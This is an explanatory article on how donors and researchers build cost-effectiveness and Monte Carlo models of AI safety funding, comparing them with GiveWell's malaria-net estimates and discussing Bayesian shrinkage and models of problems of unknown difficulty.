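# Monte Carlo cost-effectiveness models of AI safety interventions

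## How a cost-effectiveness model of AI safety work is built

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. A cost-effectiveness model of this work estimates how much good a donor or government does by spending a given sum on it, for example on technical research, policy work or training new researchers. Donors use such models to choose between AI safety projects, or between an AI safety project and a different kind of project, such as distributing malaria nets. Economists use them to estimate how much a country should spend on AI safety.

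Most of the published models come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and arithmetic to find where donations do the most good. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in that movement, built a model in 2023 that compares AI safety, animal welfare and global health on one scale. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned models to help it choose among programs for students and professionals. Large grantmakers also make their own estimates. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, an economist outside the movement, calculated what share of national income would be worth spending on this each year.

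Every cost-effectiveness model of AI safety work has to estimate effects that nobody can measure. A charity that hands out malaria nets can run a randomized trial, giving nets to some villages and not to others and then counting deaths. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Nuño Sempere, written earlier but published in July 2026) notes that such a trial for existential risk would need several copies of the world. The estimator instead writes down the steps by which a project could work and estimates the chance of success at each. Sempere admits that this departs from scientific practice. The numbers are one person's beliefs, other people may reject them, and the estimator may stop trusting them himself if he pushes them far enough.

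### The basic terms

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives, although the action will save either 1,000 lives or none.

The marginal effect of a donation is the effect of the next dollar, which is often smaller than the average effect of the dollars before it because funders tend to fund the best opportunities first. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with the donation and what would have happened without it. If a fellowship pays a researcher who would have done the same work on another grant, its counterfactual effect is close to zero.

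Health economists measure harm in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Rethink Priorities reports its results in the equivalent of DALYs averted per $1,000.

*Extinction of the human species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) defines existential risk as the risk of premature human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Extinction risk includes only the first of these. The difference affects which probabilities go into a model. For example, a world in which people live on forever under AI systems they cannot control counts as an existential catastrophe but not as an extinction, and Rethink Priorities' 2023 model leaves such outcomes out. Baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens within a stated period without the intervention.

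### From dollars to risk removed

Most models that go all the way from money to catastrophe are some version of one multiplication:

$$\text{benefit per dollar} = \frac{p \times r \times B \times V}{C}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the project has any effect, *r* the relative cut in risk if it does, *B* the baseline risk, *V* the value of averting the catastrophe and *C* the cost. Because *r* is a proportion of the baseline risk, cutting a 10% risk by a tenth removes one percentage point, not ten. The terms multiply, so a tenfold error in any one input produces a tenfold error in the answer.

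Suppose a research project costs $10 million and has a 1% chance of having any effect. If it works, it cuts a baseline risk of 10% by one part in a thousand. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.10, or one in a million. A hundred such projects would cost $1 billion and reduce the risk by an expected one in ten thousand, so the cost-effectiveness is one basis point (0.01 percentage points) per $1 billion.

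Converting that result to DALYs requires a value for *V*. Suppose, for illustration, that only people alive today count, and that 8 billion of them have 40 healthy years left on average. Extinction would then cause 320 billion DALYs, and reducing its probability by one in a million would avert 320,000 of them, or 32 per $1,000. Counting future generations as well would make that figure far larger.

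Is 1 basis point per $1 billion any good? Sempere separates three comparisons that he thinks people have confused, with inflated valuations as the result:

- One can price a saved world at what people would pay for their own lives, say $50,000 to $100,000 for each year. Almost any project then looks cheap.
- One can ask what it would cost to do as much good through the best global health charities. At $5,000 a life and 7 billion lives, a basis point is worth $3.5 billion, and the project passes. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy once gave a figure of $20 billion per basis point, which Sempere reads as a threshold of this sort.
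- One can ask for the cheapest basis point that a limited budget can buy. Sempere imagines the existential-risk community spending all its money to bring the risk to zero, and arrives at about $5.4 million per basis point. The example costs nearly two hundred times as much.

He considers only the last comparison relevant to choosing among existential-risk projects. He thinks funders should eagerly accept a price of $5.4 million and can quickly reject any project priced above about $3 billion. The example falls in the wide range between those figures.

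The inputs for a single project are so small that few people have intuitions about them, so Sempere also works from the top down. He guesses that the whole AI safety community has so far removed between 0.01% and 2% of existential risk, with 300 to 10,000 people each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year over careers of three to seven years. Dividing cost by effect gives between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point. The upper end is about 700 times the lower, even though the estimate leaves out possible harms from the community. SoGive, which commissioned the work, also suspected that several of the inputs were inaccurate.

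### Stopping at research

Some modellers deliberately estimate only the research a program directly produces, leaving out baseline risk, risk reduction and the value of survival. The Center for AI Safety does this for field-building, which receives a good deal of AI safety money and includes courses, workshops, prizes and stipends that bring people into the field or keep them there. It measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). A QARY is a year of AI safety research weighted by the researcher's ability and the relevance of the work. A program's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with the program minus the expected number without it, and its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by the expected cost.

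The Center uses QARYs because a figure in basis points would require strong assumptions about how research turns into safety. Evaluators can at least partly check, and fairly soon, how many people a workshop reaches and what they go on to study. But QARYs allow a narrower range of comparisons. They exclude work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. A donor also can't compare a workshop with a malaria net or a lobbying campaign without an exchange rate between research years and whatever the other project produces. The Center suggests that users could set such a rate, but justifying it in terms of risk would require the assumptions that QARYs were meant to avoid.

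### Monte Carlo simulation

So far every input has been a single number, but modellers are rarely that certain. A modeller would more likely estimate a project's chance of mattering at between 0.1% and 10% than at exactly 1%. Monte Carlo simulation takes such ranges as inputs and produces a range of results.

The modeller first chooses a probability distribution for each input, which describes how likely different values are. In medicine, modellers can usually draw on studies. The glossary of the York Health Economics Consortium (YHEC) matches a normal distribution, or bell curve, to measures such as relative risk reductions. In AI safety, modellers rely mostly on judgement. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns in its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) that distributions based on expert judgement may be considerably biased, and that readers can mistake them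 for hard data unless the analyst says plainly where they came from.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, is a common choice when a guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. For the $10 million project, both the chance of any effect and the relative cut in risk can be modeled this way. The 90% confidence range is 0.1% to 10% for the chance of any effect and one in 10,000 to one in 100 for the relative cut. The medians are the earlier values, 1% and one in 1,000, and the baseline risk stays at 10%.

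The computer now draws one random value for each uncertain input, multiplies everything out, stores the answer and starts again. Compilers of greenhouse gas inventories run the same loop on emission factors, as the GHG Institute describes it. Five made-up draws show what comes out:

| Chance of any effect | Relative cut in risk | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
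| 0.3% | 0.0010 | 0.3 |
| 2.0% | 0.0005 | 1.0 |
| 0.8% | 0.0020 | 1.6 |
| 6.0% | 0.0050 | 30.0 |

The median, the middle value, is 1. The mean is 6.6, and nearly all of it comes from the last row.

Many thousands of draws give much the same picture. The median stays at 1 basis point per $1 billion, the mean settles at about 7, and 90% of the results lie between 0.04 and 26. Some 84% of the draws fall below the mean, and the top 5% of them supply more than 60% of it. This happens because the inputs multiply. A draw 25 times above the median adds a great deal to the average, while a draw 25 times below it can take away hardly anything, since the result cannot fall below zero. (If the project can also backfire, meaning raise the risk it was meant to lower, results can go below zero, and a few extreme draws can then pull the mean down just as hard.)

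A modeller who enters the middle of each range as the "best guess" for every input therefore gets 1, when the expected value is 7. Entering the mean of each input would give 7, at least if the inputs vary independently. Cost needs more care because it is the denominator, and the average of a set of ratios is not the ratio of the averages. For a project whose cost is equally likely to be $5 million or $20 million, averaging the ratios gives a result 56% higher than dividing the averages. The Center for AI Safety avoids this problem by dividing expected benefit by expected cost.

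The example doesn't need simulation, because the product of two lognormals is also lognormal and a formula gives the answer. When a reader of Rethink Priorities' announcement asked why its model did not calculate results directly, Rethink Priorities replied that a direct calculation "will work until it doesn't, and then it won't work at all". Simulation is slower and noisier, but it lets the modeller add branches and time periods without redoing the mathematics. The reply seems fair for a model that Rethink Priorities intends to keep changing.

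A bigger worry is that the draws above treat the two inputs as independent, when a project with a better chance of working might well also work on a larger scale. If the logarithms of the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the mean rises from 7 to about 19, while the median does not change. The EPA asks analysts to report such dependencies, or to test a range of them where data are lacking, especially when the high end of the results matters. It also asks them to check whether the mean and extremes of the results stabilize as the number of draws grows and, if not, to consider how good their information about the extremes of the inputs was. Analysts typically know least about those extremes, which also account for most of the value in a model of AI safety.

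### Uncertainty about an input and chance in the world

The values drawn so far are for uncertain inputs, but the outcome also depends on luck. Even if the chance of success were known to be exactly 1%, the project would still either work or fail. In *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty*, a standard for health economists, Briggs, Weinstein and colleagues call this luck stochastic or first-order uncertainty, and call ignorance about the inputs parameter or second-order uncertainty. More research can reduce only parameter uncertainty.

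In each run of its model, Rethink Priorities randomly samples whether the critical events go well. If they do, the result is the full value of the intervention. Otherwise, it is zero or a loss. A modeller could instead multiply each result by the probability of success, so that a 30% chance of failure reduces it by 30%. Sampling the failures lets a donor see how likely the money is to achieve nothing, which matters to anyone who cares about more than the average.

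This takes a lot of computation when the event is rare. If the inputs of the $10 million project stay fixed but each run also draws whether the project averts a catastrophe, it will do so in one run in a million on average. Rethink Priorities' default was 150,000 runs, which would contain an average of 0.15 such cases. About 86% of the time, the simulation would contain none, and the estimated cost-effectiveness would be zero. In most of the remaining simulations, exactly one run would avert a catastrophe, and the estimate would be nearly seven times too high. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes around a hundred such runs, and so around a hundred million runs in total. Rethink Priorities, whose model has further sources of spread, found that its averages settled only after billions of runs.

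In this version the median is zero regardless of the number of runs, while the mean is still 1 basis point per $1 billion. A donor who maximises expected value will look only at the mean, and so may fund a project that almost certainly does nothing.

Extra runs reduce sampling noise, but they cannot correct a wrong formula. Briggs and colleagues list uncertainty about the model itself as a separate level, called structural uncertainty. If the modeller leaves out the possibility that an intervention backfires, even a billion runs will not include it, and the spread of results will not reveal the omission.

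## The global health benchmark: how GiveWell estimates cost-effectiveness

Donors who compare AI safety with global health usually take the global health figure from GiveWell, a US non-profit that looks for the programs that save or improve the most lives per dollar. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) describes the basic method, which is to multiply the size of a problem by the share of it that a program removes, then divide by the cost. AI safety modellers do the same kind of multiplication, but many of GiveWell's inputs are based on trials or surveys.

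### One malaria net grant, link by link

In August 2025 GiveWell recommended $9.6 million for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that funds insecticide-treated nets, to run a campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell (2026) estimates that the campaign does 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark. The grant pays only to deliver the nets, which an earlier grant bought, but the model includes the full cost of buying and delivering them.

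Reaching one child under five costs $24, so the money covers 400,000 children. GiveWell thinks 24% of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves about 300,000 additional children. Each gets 1.5 years of protection. Malaria would otherwise kill 1.1% of them a year, and the nets prevent half of those deaths. The nets therefore avert 2,500 deaths, at $3,800 each.

The last step, the effect of nets on deaths, has the best evidence. GiveWell relies mainly on a meta-analysis of 23 randomized trials. For a $276 million grant in 2026, its largest ever, it also looked for the effect in Congolese survey data. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that campaigns had significantly reduced the risk of child death. The results in *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* are weaker than that wording suggests. Children born in the year after a campaign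 had 16% lower mortality, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3. A joint test of all the groups born after campaigns gives a clearer result (p = 0.021). GiveWell's model implies a fall of at most about 14%, so the survey is consistent with the model but too imprecise to establish the size of the effect.

Estimates of malaria mortality are much less certain. GiveWell combines figures from the Global Burden of Disease project and a United Nations group. In *Against Malaria Foundation*, its analysis of the December 2024 grant that bought the Ituri nets, GiveWell admitted that it didn't deeply understand why its sources differ. It has since looked for outside checks. Researchers who took tissue samples in Sierra Leone found that malaria contributed to about 43% of deaths, while GiveWell estimates 56% for the DRC.

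Survey teams can measure how long nets last. In the DRC, more than 80% of children under one slept under a net just after a campaign, about half did two years later, and around 20% did after three years. But nobody can observe what share of children would have had nets without the campaign. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that GiveWell's staff had been underestimating this share. Correcting the mistake cut their estimate of the cost-effectiveness of nets by 20–25%.

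To compare averted deaths with the benchmark, GiveWell uses moral weights, which set the value of one kind of benefit relative to another. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit. GiveWell values saving a newborn at 84 units and a five-year-old at 134, and it used 116 for under-five malaria deaths in the December 2024 grant. The benchmark is the good done by giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day, which GiveWell puts at about 0.003 units per dollar, or 0.0034 in its 2024 spreadsheet. Nets that avert a death for $3,800 produce 116 ÷ 3,800, or about 0.03 units per dollar, nine times the 0.0034 benchmark.

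The weights come partly from a 2019 survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, which GiveWell paid the research firm IDinsight to run. About 38% of respondents always chose to avert child deaths, even when the alternative was worth $10 million. GiveWell's staff say in *IDinsight*, a 2025 grant page for follow-up research, that how they handle these answers greatly affects the weights.

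Averting deaths among children under five accounts for only 63% of the benefits. Averting deaths among older people accounts for another 17%, and higher incomes later in life for the protected children account for 21%. Including all three brings the figure to about 14x. GiveWell then adds 53% for other benefits and downsides, subtracts 25% for factors specific to the grantee, and subtracts about 5% for effects on other funders' money, which results in 16x.

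Most of that 5% is for what GiveWell calls funging, where a grant displaces money that another funder would have spent. GiveWell lowered its estimate of the chance of this in Ituri from 15% to 5% because US aid cuts had left the Global Fund, the largest malaria funder, short of money. The adjustment can be far larger, and was a reduction of one third in a 2023 illustration for Uganda.

By May 2026, GiveWell had lowered its funding bar from 8x to 6x because it expected to have more money to give (GiveWell, 2026).

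### Ranges around the best guess

GiveWell ranks programs by its best guess, but it now also publishes 25th and 75th percentiles for the main inputs. The last column gives the result for Ituri when one input is set to its 25th or 75th percentile and the others are unchanged.

| Input | Best guess | 25th–75th percentile | Multiple of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child reached | $24 | $18 to $30 | 21x to 13x |
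| Children with a net anyway | 24% | 15% to 32% | 18x to 14x |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 11x to 21x |
| Malaria mortality | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | 6x to 25x |
| Effect on malaria deaths | 50% | 40% to 60% | 13x to 19x |
| Other benefits and downsides | +53% | +42% to +63% | 15x to 17x |
| Grantee-level factors | −25% | −50% to 0% | 11x to 21x |
| Funging | −4% | −6% to −1% | 15x to 16x |

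Combining all the pessimistic values, then all the optimistic ones, gives a much wider overall range than a simulation would. *Incorporating and visualizing uncertainty in cost effectiveness analyses* (Jamie E and David Moss, 2023) describes this method as a common first step and contrasts it with a probabilistic model. For Ituri, the method would give roughly 1.5x to more than 80x, but if the eight inputs vary independently, the chance that all of them fall in their worst quarter is about one in 65,000. For the Uganda illustration, GiveWell's best guess was 18x, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of 7x to 27x.

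Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao spent about 300 hours turning GiveWell's models of its top charities into full distributions. For AMF the mean rose by only 2.4%, and the top of the 95% interval was less than three times the bottom. They then estimated the value of knowing each charity's true cost-effectiveness at no more than 11.3% of GiveWell's budget. They suggested spending a tenth of that, since real research never removes all uncertainty.

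Nolan and colleagues' intervals are probably too narrow. They say that when a distribution had very long tails or a sizeable chance of a negative result, they assumed they had made a mistake and "fixed" it. They also left out the possibility that the models were wrong. This may not matter much for bed nets, but in an AI safety model a few extreme draws can supply most of the mean, so trimming the tails would change the result.

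### The break-even point for AI safety

How much extinction risk would an AI safety project have to remove to match GiveWell, if only people alive today count? The following is arithmetic, not a published estimate. Rethink Priorities' 2023 model puts GiveWell's bar at about 21 DALYs per $1,000, so $1 billion spent at the bar averts 21 million DALYs. If extinction killed 8 billion people with 35 healthy years left each, it would cause 280 billion DALYs. The break-even point is therefore

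$$\frac{21 \text{ million}}{280 \text{ billion}} = 0.000075 = 0.75 \text{ basis points per \$1 billion.}$$

With a baseline risk of 10%, that is a relative reduction of about 1 in 1,300. The $10 million project from the earlier example, at 1 basis point per $1 billion, would meet the threshold.

The calculation assumes that extinction would come soon, that later years of life count as much as earlier ones, and that only the lives of people alive today matter. It also treats a guaranteed small reduction in risk as equal to a tiny chance of a large one.

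The bar has moved since 2023. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects its health grants to save a year of healthy life for every $100, or 10 DALYs per $1,000. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) equates that with about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale. At the same conversion rate, GiveWell's 6x bar is about 13 DALYs per $1,000 and the Ituri grant is about 36.

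| Change to the assumptions | Break-even (basis points per $1 billion) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| 40 healthy years left per person | 0.66 |
| 20 years left, because the catastrophe comes later | 1.3 |
| GiveWell's current 6x bar | 0.48 |
| Coefficient Giving's current bar | 0.36 |
| The Ituri grant instead of a bar | 1.3 |
| $5,000 per life and 7 billion lives, as in Sempere's comparison | 0.29 |

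The highest of these break-even points is less than five times the lowest. Sempere's estimates of what the AI safety community has achieved per dollar differ by a factor of about 700, so the break-even point is easier to estimate. His most pessimistic figure, $1.25 billion per basis point, equals 0.8 basis points per $1 billion, which still just passes the original test. The match is loose because his figures cover all existential risk and average past spending. If his range is accepted as it stands, AI safety is at least competitive with malaria nets, even without counting future generations.

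### Why the estimates may not be comparable

In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against taking such figures at face value. He considered a rough calculation only one piece of evidence about how good a project is, and weak evidence if most of its inputs are guesses. He argued that donors should combine it with a prior, meaning what they would have believed about such a project before seeing the calculation. The noisier the estimate, the closer they should stay to the prior, even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

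Choosing the project with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 projects are all as good as the benchmark, and an evaluator estimates each one with some error. If the errors are typically a factor of 1.8, the highest estimate will be around 4 times the benchmark. If they are typically a factor of ten, it will be around 300 times, and the evaluator will fund an ordinary project believing it is extraordinary. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

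The standard remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the prior. For quantities that can be wrong by large factors it is easiest to work with logarithms:

$$\text{adjusted} = w \times \text{estimate} + (1-w) \times \text{prior}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here σ<sub>p</sub> is the spread of true cost-effectiveness among projects and σ<sub>e</sub> is the typical error of the estimate. Suppose a net program has an estimate of 10x with a typical error of a factor of 1.8, and an AI safety project has an estimate of 1,000x with a typical error of a factor of 32. Suppose also that the typical project is 1x and about two-thirds of projects are within a factor of 3.2 of it. The net estimate then gets a weight of 0.8 and the AI safety estimate gets 0.1. The medians fall to 6.3x for the net program and 2x for the AI safety project, and the expected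 values fall to about 7x and 4x. The AI safety project therefore ranks below the net program, although its original estimate was 100 times higher.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If two-thirds of projects lie within a factor of ten of the typical one, the expected values become 10x for nets and about 52x for AI safety, so AI safety again has the higher expected value. The prior is a guess, because nobody has a data set of AI safety projects with known results from which to measure that spread. A donor who thinks of charities in general might choose the narrow prior, while one who thinks of scientific research, where a few successes may account for most of the value, might choose the wide one. Karnofsky's argument shows that the raw 1,000x is no use alone, but it can't show which project is better.

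Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, recommended that it run Monte Carlo simulations and judge each program by a low percentile, such as the 20th, so that programs with noisy estimates would not rank highly by chance. GiveWell replied that it already adjusts the inputs sceptically, and that using a low percentile would move its estimates further from what it believes. For deworming, for example, it keeps only 13% of the income gain that researchers found in the main long-run trial. It conceded that its data on insecticide resistance were probably mostly noise, and that it can't check most of its adjustments because it never observes the true values.

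An AI safety modeller can make the same reply. Someone who gives a project a 1% chance of having any effect has presumably already allowed for the fact that most research fails, so shrinking the result again would count that twice. But GiveWell adjusts a number from a trial, so other people can look at the trial and argue about the discount. When the 1% comes from judgement, readers can't tell how much scepticism it already includes.

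Estimates become less certain the further ahead they look. *Causes and uncertainty* (Rethink Priorities, 2023), which introduces a series of reports, describes work by David Rhys Bernard that uses data to estimate how this uncertainty grows. A Bayesian would therefore put less weight on longer-term estimates. For example, using invented numbers rather than Bernard's, if the error variance grows in proportion to time and equals the prior variance at ten years, the estimate gets half the weight at ten years, 9% at a hundred and 1% at a thousand. This affects models that count distant generations much more than the break-even calculation above, which needs only the lifetimes of people alive now.

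Estimates for nets have this problem too. About a fifth of the estimated value in Ituri comes from what the children will earn as adults. For practical reasons, GiveWell also models only the most important benefits (GiveWell, 2021). A net campaign may affect population, politics and economic growth for generations, but no trial has measured those effects. The precise figure for nets therefore covers only part of their effect, and a donor who cares about all of it is uncertain about nets too. Assuming that the omitted effects probably average out to zero is another prior. Estimates of the measured effects can also change considerably. GiveWell now rates cash transfers from the charity GiveDirectly, which it long used as a reference point, three to four times as highly as it did before.

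### What funders do

Coefficient Giving values everything in its global health and wellbeing portfolio in one unit, the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It counts equal percentage gains in income equally, so $1 to someone living on $500 a year is worth 100 units. A year of healthy life is worth 100,000 units. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered its funding bar from about 2,000 units per dollar to about 1,000, mainly because it expects more money in future years.

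Organisations that use the same unit can still reach different estimates. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which Coefficient Giving and GiveWell compared their assessments of a sample of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but about three times GiveWell's for Coefficient Giving's own grants, which include riskier bets on policy and research. The gap was larger where the evidence was thinner, even though the two organisations use similar methods and were assessing the same global health grants. Coefficient Giving gave both teams' views equal weight and settled on a conversion factor of 1.6.

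The bar of 1,000 doesn't apply to AI safety. Coefficient Giving keeps catastrophic risks in a separate portfolio, and has defended the split as "worldview diversification", which means backing several moral and empirical outlooks instead of giving everything to the one with the highest estimate. Where it finds direct estimates too difficult or error-prone, it considers how important, neglected and tractable a problem is. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, sees diversification as a modest extra reason to fund GiveWell's safer grants, while his colleague Otis Reid thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for it.

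Open Philanthropy once priced existential risk reduction at $20 billion per basis point, a figure Sempere discusses. At that price, a project could qualify by reducing risk by 0.05 basis points per $1 billion, a fifteenth of the reduction needed to break even when counting only people alive today.

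## Models of a research problem whose difficulty is unknown

A donor who has chosen a funding bar still has to estimate how much risk a research grant would remove. With malaria nets, a second campaign costs about as much as the first and protects about as many children. The effect of research funding is harder to estimate because nobody knows whether making advanced AI safe would take $1 billion of work or $1 trillion. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a rule for valuing extra money when a problem's difficulty is unknown. Several later models of AI safety research use this rule.

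### Deriving the rule

Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D, which is the amount of spending needed to solve it completely. Spending any less achieves nothing. His model is meant for one-off problems, such as answering a research question or changing a policy, where past tasks give little idea of the cost. As a rough test for this much uncertainty, he suggests that no tenfold range of costs, say from $1 billion to $10 billion, should seem more than 30% likely to contain D.

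He then spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. If x is the least that could plausibly be enough and y is the most, the chance that a total of z solves the problem is

$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

Every doubling of z adds the same amount to this chance, which is why people call the returns logarithmic. Differentiating with respect to z gives the chance that the next dollar makes the difference:

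$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/x)}$$

The logarithm is a constant, so the chance is proportional to 1/z. If a field has already spent z without success, D must be greater than z. Removing the lower values and rescaling the rest replaces x with z, and the chance becomes 1/(z ln(y/z)).

Suppose solving a problem could cost anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion. The table shows the odds at four levels of spending, assuming the problem is still unsolved at that point.

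| Spent so far | Chance that the next $1 million solves it | Chance that doubling the total solves it |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1 in 2,600 | 13% |
| $1 billion | 1 in 4,600 | 15% |
| $2 billion | 1 in 7,800 | 18% |
| $10 billion | 1 in 23,000 | 30% |

If spending doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion without success, the chance that the next million solves the problem falls by 41%. It falls by less than half because the failure makes each remaining possible cost of a solution more likely. Someone at the $1 billion mark would expect the chance to halve exactly, to 1 in 9,200, because the second billion might solve the problem first.

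A person with no idea of the scale would start from a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance is then α/z, where a larger α makes very high costs less likely. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people will find it easier to guess y than α.

A bad guess at y has little effect on the result. If the upper limit in the example rises a hundredfold, to $10 trillion, the odds at $1 billion fall only by half. Cotton-Barratt writes the benefit of the next dollar as kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution and k reflects how likely and how near a solution is. These terms match the scale (B), neglectedness (1/z) and tractability (k) that GiveWell and the careers charity 80,000 Hours already used as an informal checklist. If a problem might turn out to be easy, its remaining difficulty will seldom change the answer by much more than a factor of ten. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability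 range (under certain assumptions)* gives a somewhat wider range of two to three orders of magnitude. The rule does not hold for a perpetual-motion machine, which is probably impossible, or for travel to other stars, which certainly won't happen soon.

The difference between average and marginal returns also matters. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected that its model assumed a 10% chance that alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) would avert disaster, then divided that chance by the number of people in the field, even though 500 people should have well over half the chance of 1,000. In the example above, the first $1 billion buys a 50% chance of success, or an average of 1 in 2,000 per million. Under the same starting beliefs, the next million buys 1 in 9,200. Sempere's top-down figures also average past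 spending, so they overstate the value of the next dollar if returns are logarithmic.

### What a deadline changes

Cotton-Barratt's own example was nuclear fusion. If other funders spend R a year, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year, and the expected benefit is roughly

$$\frac{pB}{R\,\ln(y/z)}$$

where p is the chance of success before total spending reaches y. He guessed at $5 billion of annual spending, $1,000 billion of annual benefit and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. Each dollar then produces about $22 of benefit to society.

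AI safety research has to be finished before dangerous systems are built, whereas a fusion reactor is still worth having if it arrives ten years late. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) therefore changes the formula to divide by everything the field will spend before the deadline, including money not yet given. Suppose the field in the example has spent $1 billion and will have spent $10 billion by the deadline. Another million dollars today helps only if D is just above $10 billion, which has a 1 in 46,000 chance. Dividing by past spending alone would overstate this chance tenfold.

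In these models, work aimed at an early deadline is worth more, other things equal, because fewer other people will have time to contribute. Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years ahead, and asked colleagues for the inputs. Their median answers made the early scenario 0.22 times as likely as the late one and present work 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the late one. They also implied that the late scenario would attract ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these three numbers gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario looked about three times as valuable.

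Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work today attracts later work in proportion. Only past work then matters, and the median answer was that the late scenario had received three times as much as the early one. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours the late scenario by a factor of about 1.5. Individual answers varied so much (from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work) that he thought one person's inputs might firmly favour the early scenario and another's the late one.

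### Early tools

The Global Priorities Project, with which Cotton-Barratt also worked, turned this method into an online calculator for people thinking of joining the field. According to its announcement, *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, the main inputs are the user's estimates of the total existential risk from AI, the eventual size of the safety community, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the community would avert. If these are 10%, 1,000 people and a tenth, sharing the benefit of a doubling equally among the 1,000 newcomers gives each a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. With logarithmic returns, the first newcomer's chance is higher, at about 1 in 69,000.

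The calculator's makers suggested that anyone whose result was much less than 1 in 10 billion should look for something else to do, since fewer than 10 billion people share whatever influence the present has over the future. The example's result is more than 100,000 times that threshold, so this test would rule out very few people. The makers expected answers to be right to within a few orders of magnitude. One reader objected that the calculator only replaced one confusing question with two others, but later conceded that the new questions were somewhat better.

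Michael Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, treated unknown difficulty as measurement error. He built a spreadsheet to decide where to donate, entered an 80% range for most inputs, and then shrank each result towards a prior by the Bayesian method described in the last section. He put the typical error in his estimate of the work needed to prevent a catastrophe at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For Cotton-Barratt, that much ignorance about difficulty is the reason returns are logarithmic, and it does little to lower a problem's estimated value. Dickens's prior had a spread of half an order of magnitude, so an error of that size would by itself reduce the weight on his estimate to only 8%.

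Shrinkage reversed Dickens's ranking of AI safety and animal advocacy. Before it, AI safety looked about 100 times better than animal advocacy. Afterwards, animal advocacy was worth 20,000 times the direct effects of GiveDirectly's cash transfers, and AI safety 10,000 times. AI safety would have come first if the error had been a factor of ten instead of 50. Both figures were also so high in large part because Dickens used generous priors for work on the far future. When he gave every cause the same prior, animal advocacy fell to 240 times and AI safety to 119 times.

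Dickens's highest figure, 100,000 times GiveDirectly, was for persuading AI researchers to care about animals. He later found that it contained an arithmetic error of several orders of magnitude, and the corrected figure was slightly below the one for AI safety. Carl Shulman, who commented at length on the inputs, pointed out that Dickens expected the research community to grow to between 200 and 10,000 people but gave early field-building very little influence on that growth. Dickens agreed with most of Shulman's points and said he would change the spreadsheet.

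The Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer research group, spent January to May 2017 deciding how to give away £10,000. The organisations it modelled included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, the project's leaders, Sittler and Jacob L, judged the quantitative models a "moderately useful contribution" and were less happy with the rest of the output.

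### Two models from 2026

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety* (Hazem, 2026) estimates the value of one more early-career researcher. It again models the risk removed per doubling of cumulative research, which is 5% by default. A student who graduates in 2029 would have about 3.6 working years before AI reaches human level, and would add 1.7 productivity-adjusted years to a field total of roughly 15,000. With Hazem's other inputs, that is worth as much as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities.

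Hazem wanted a sceptical estimate and entered a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which the post attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its published figure was 25%. Because the model multiplies its inputs, using 25% would raise its result about thirtyfold. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

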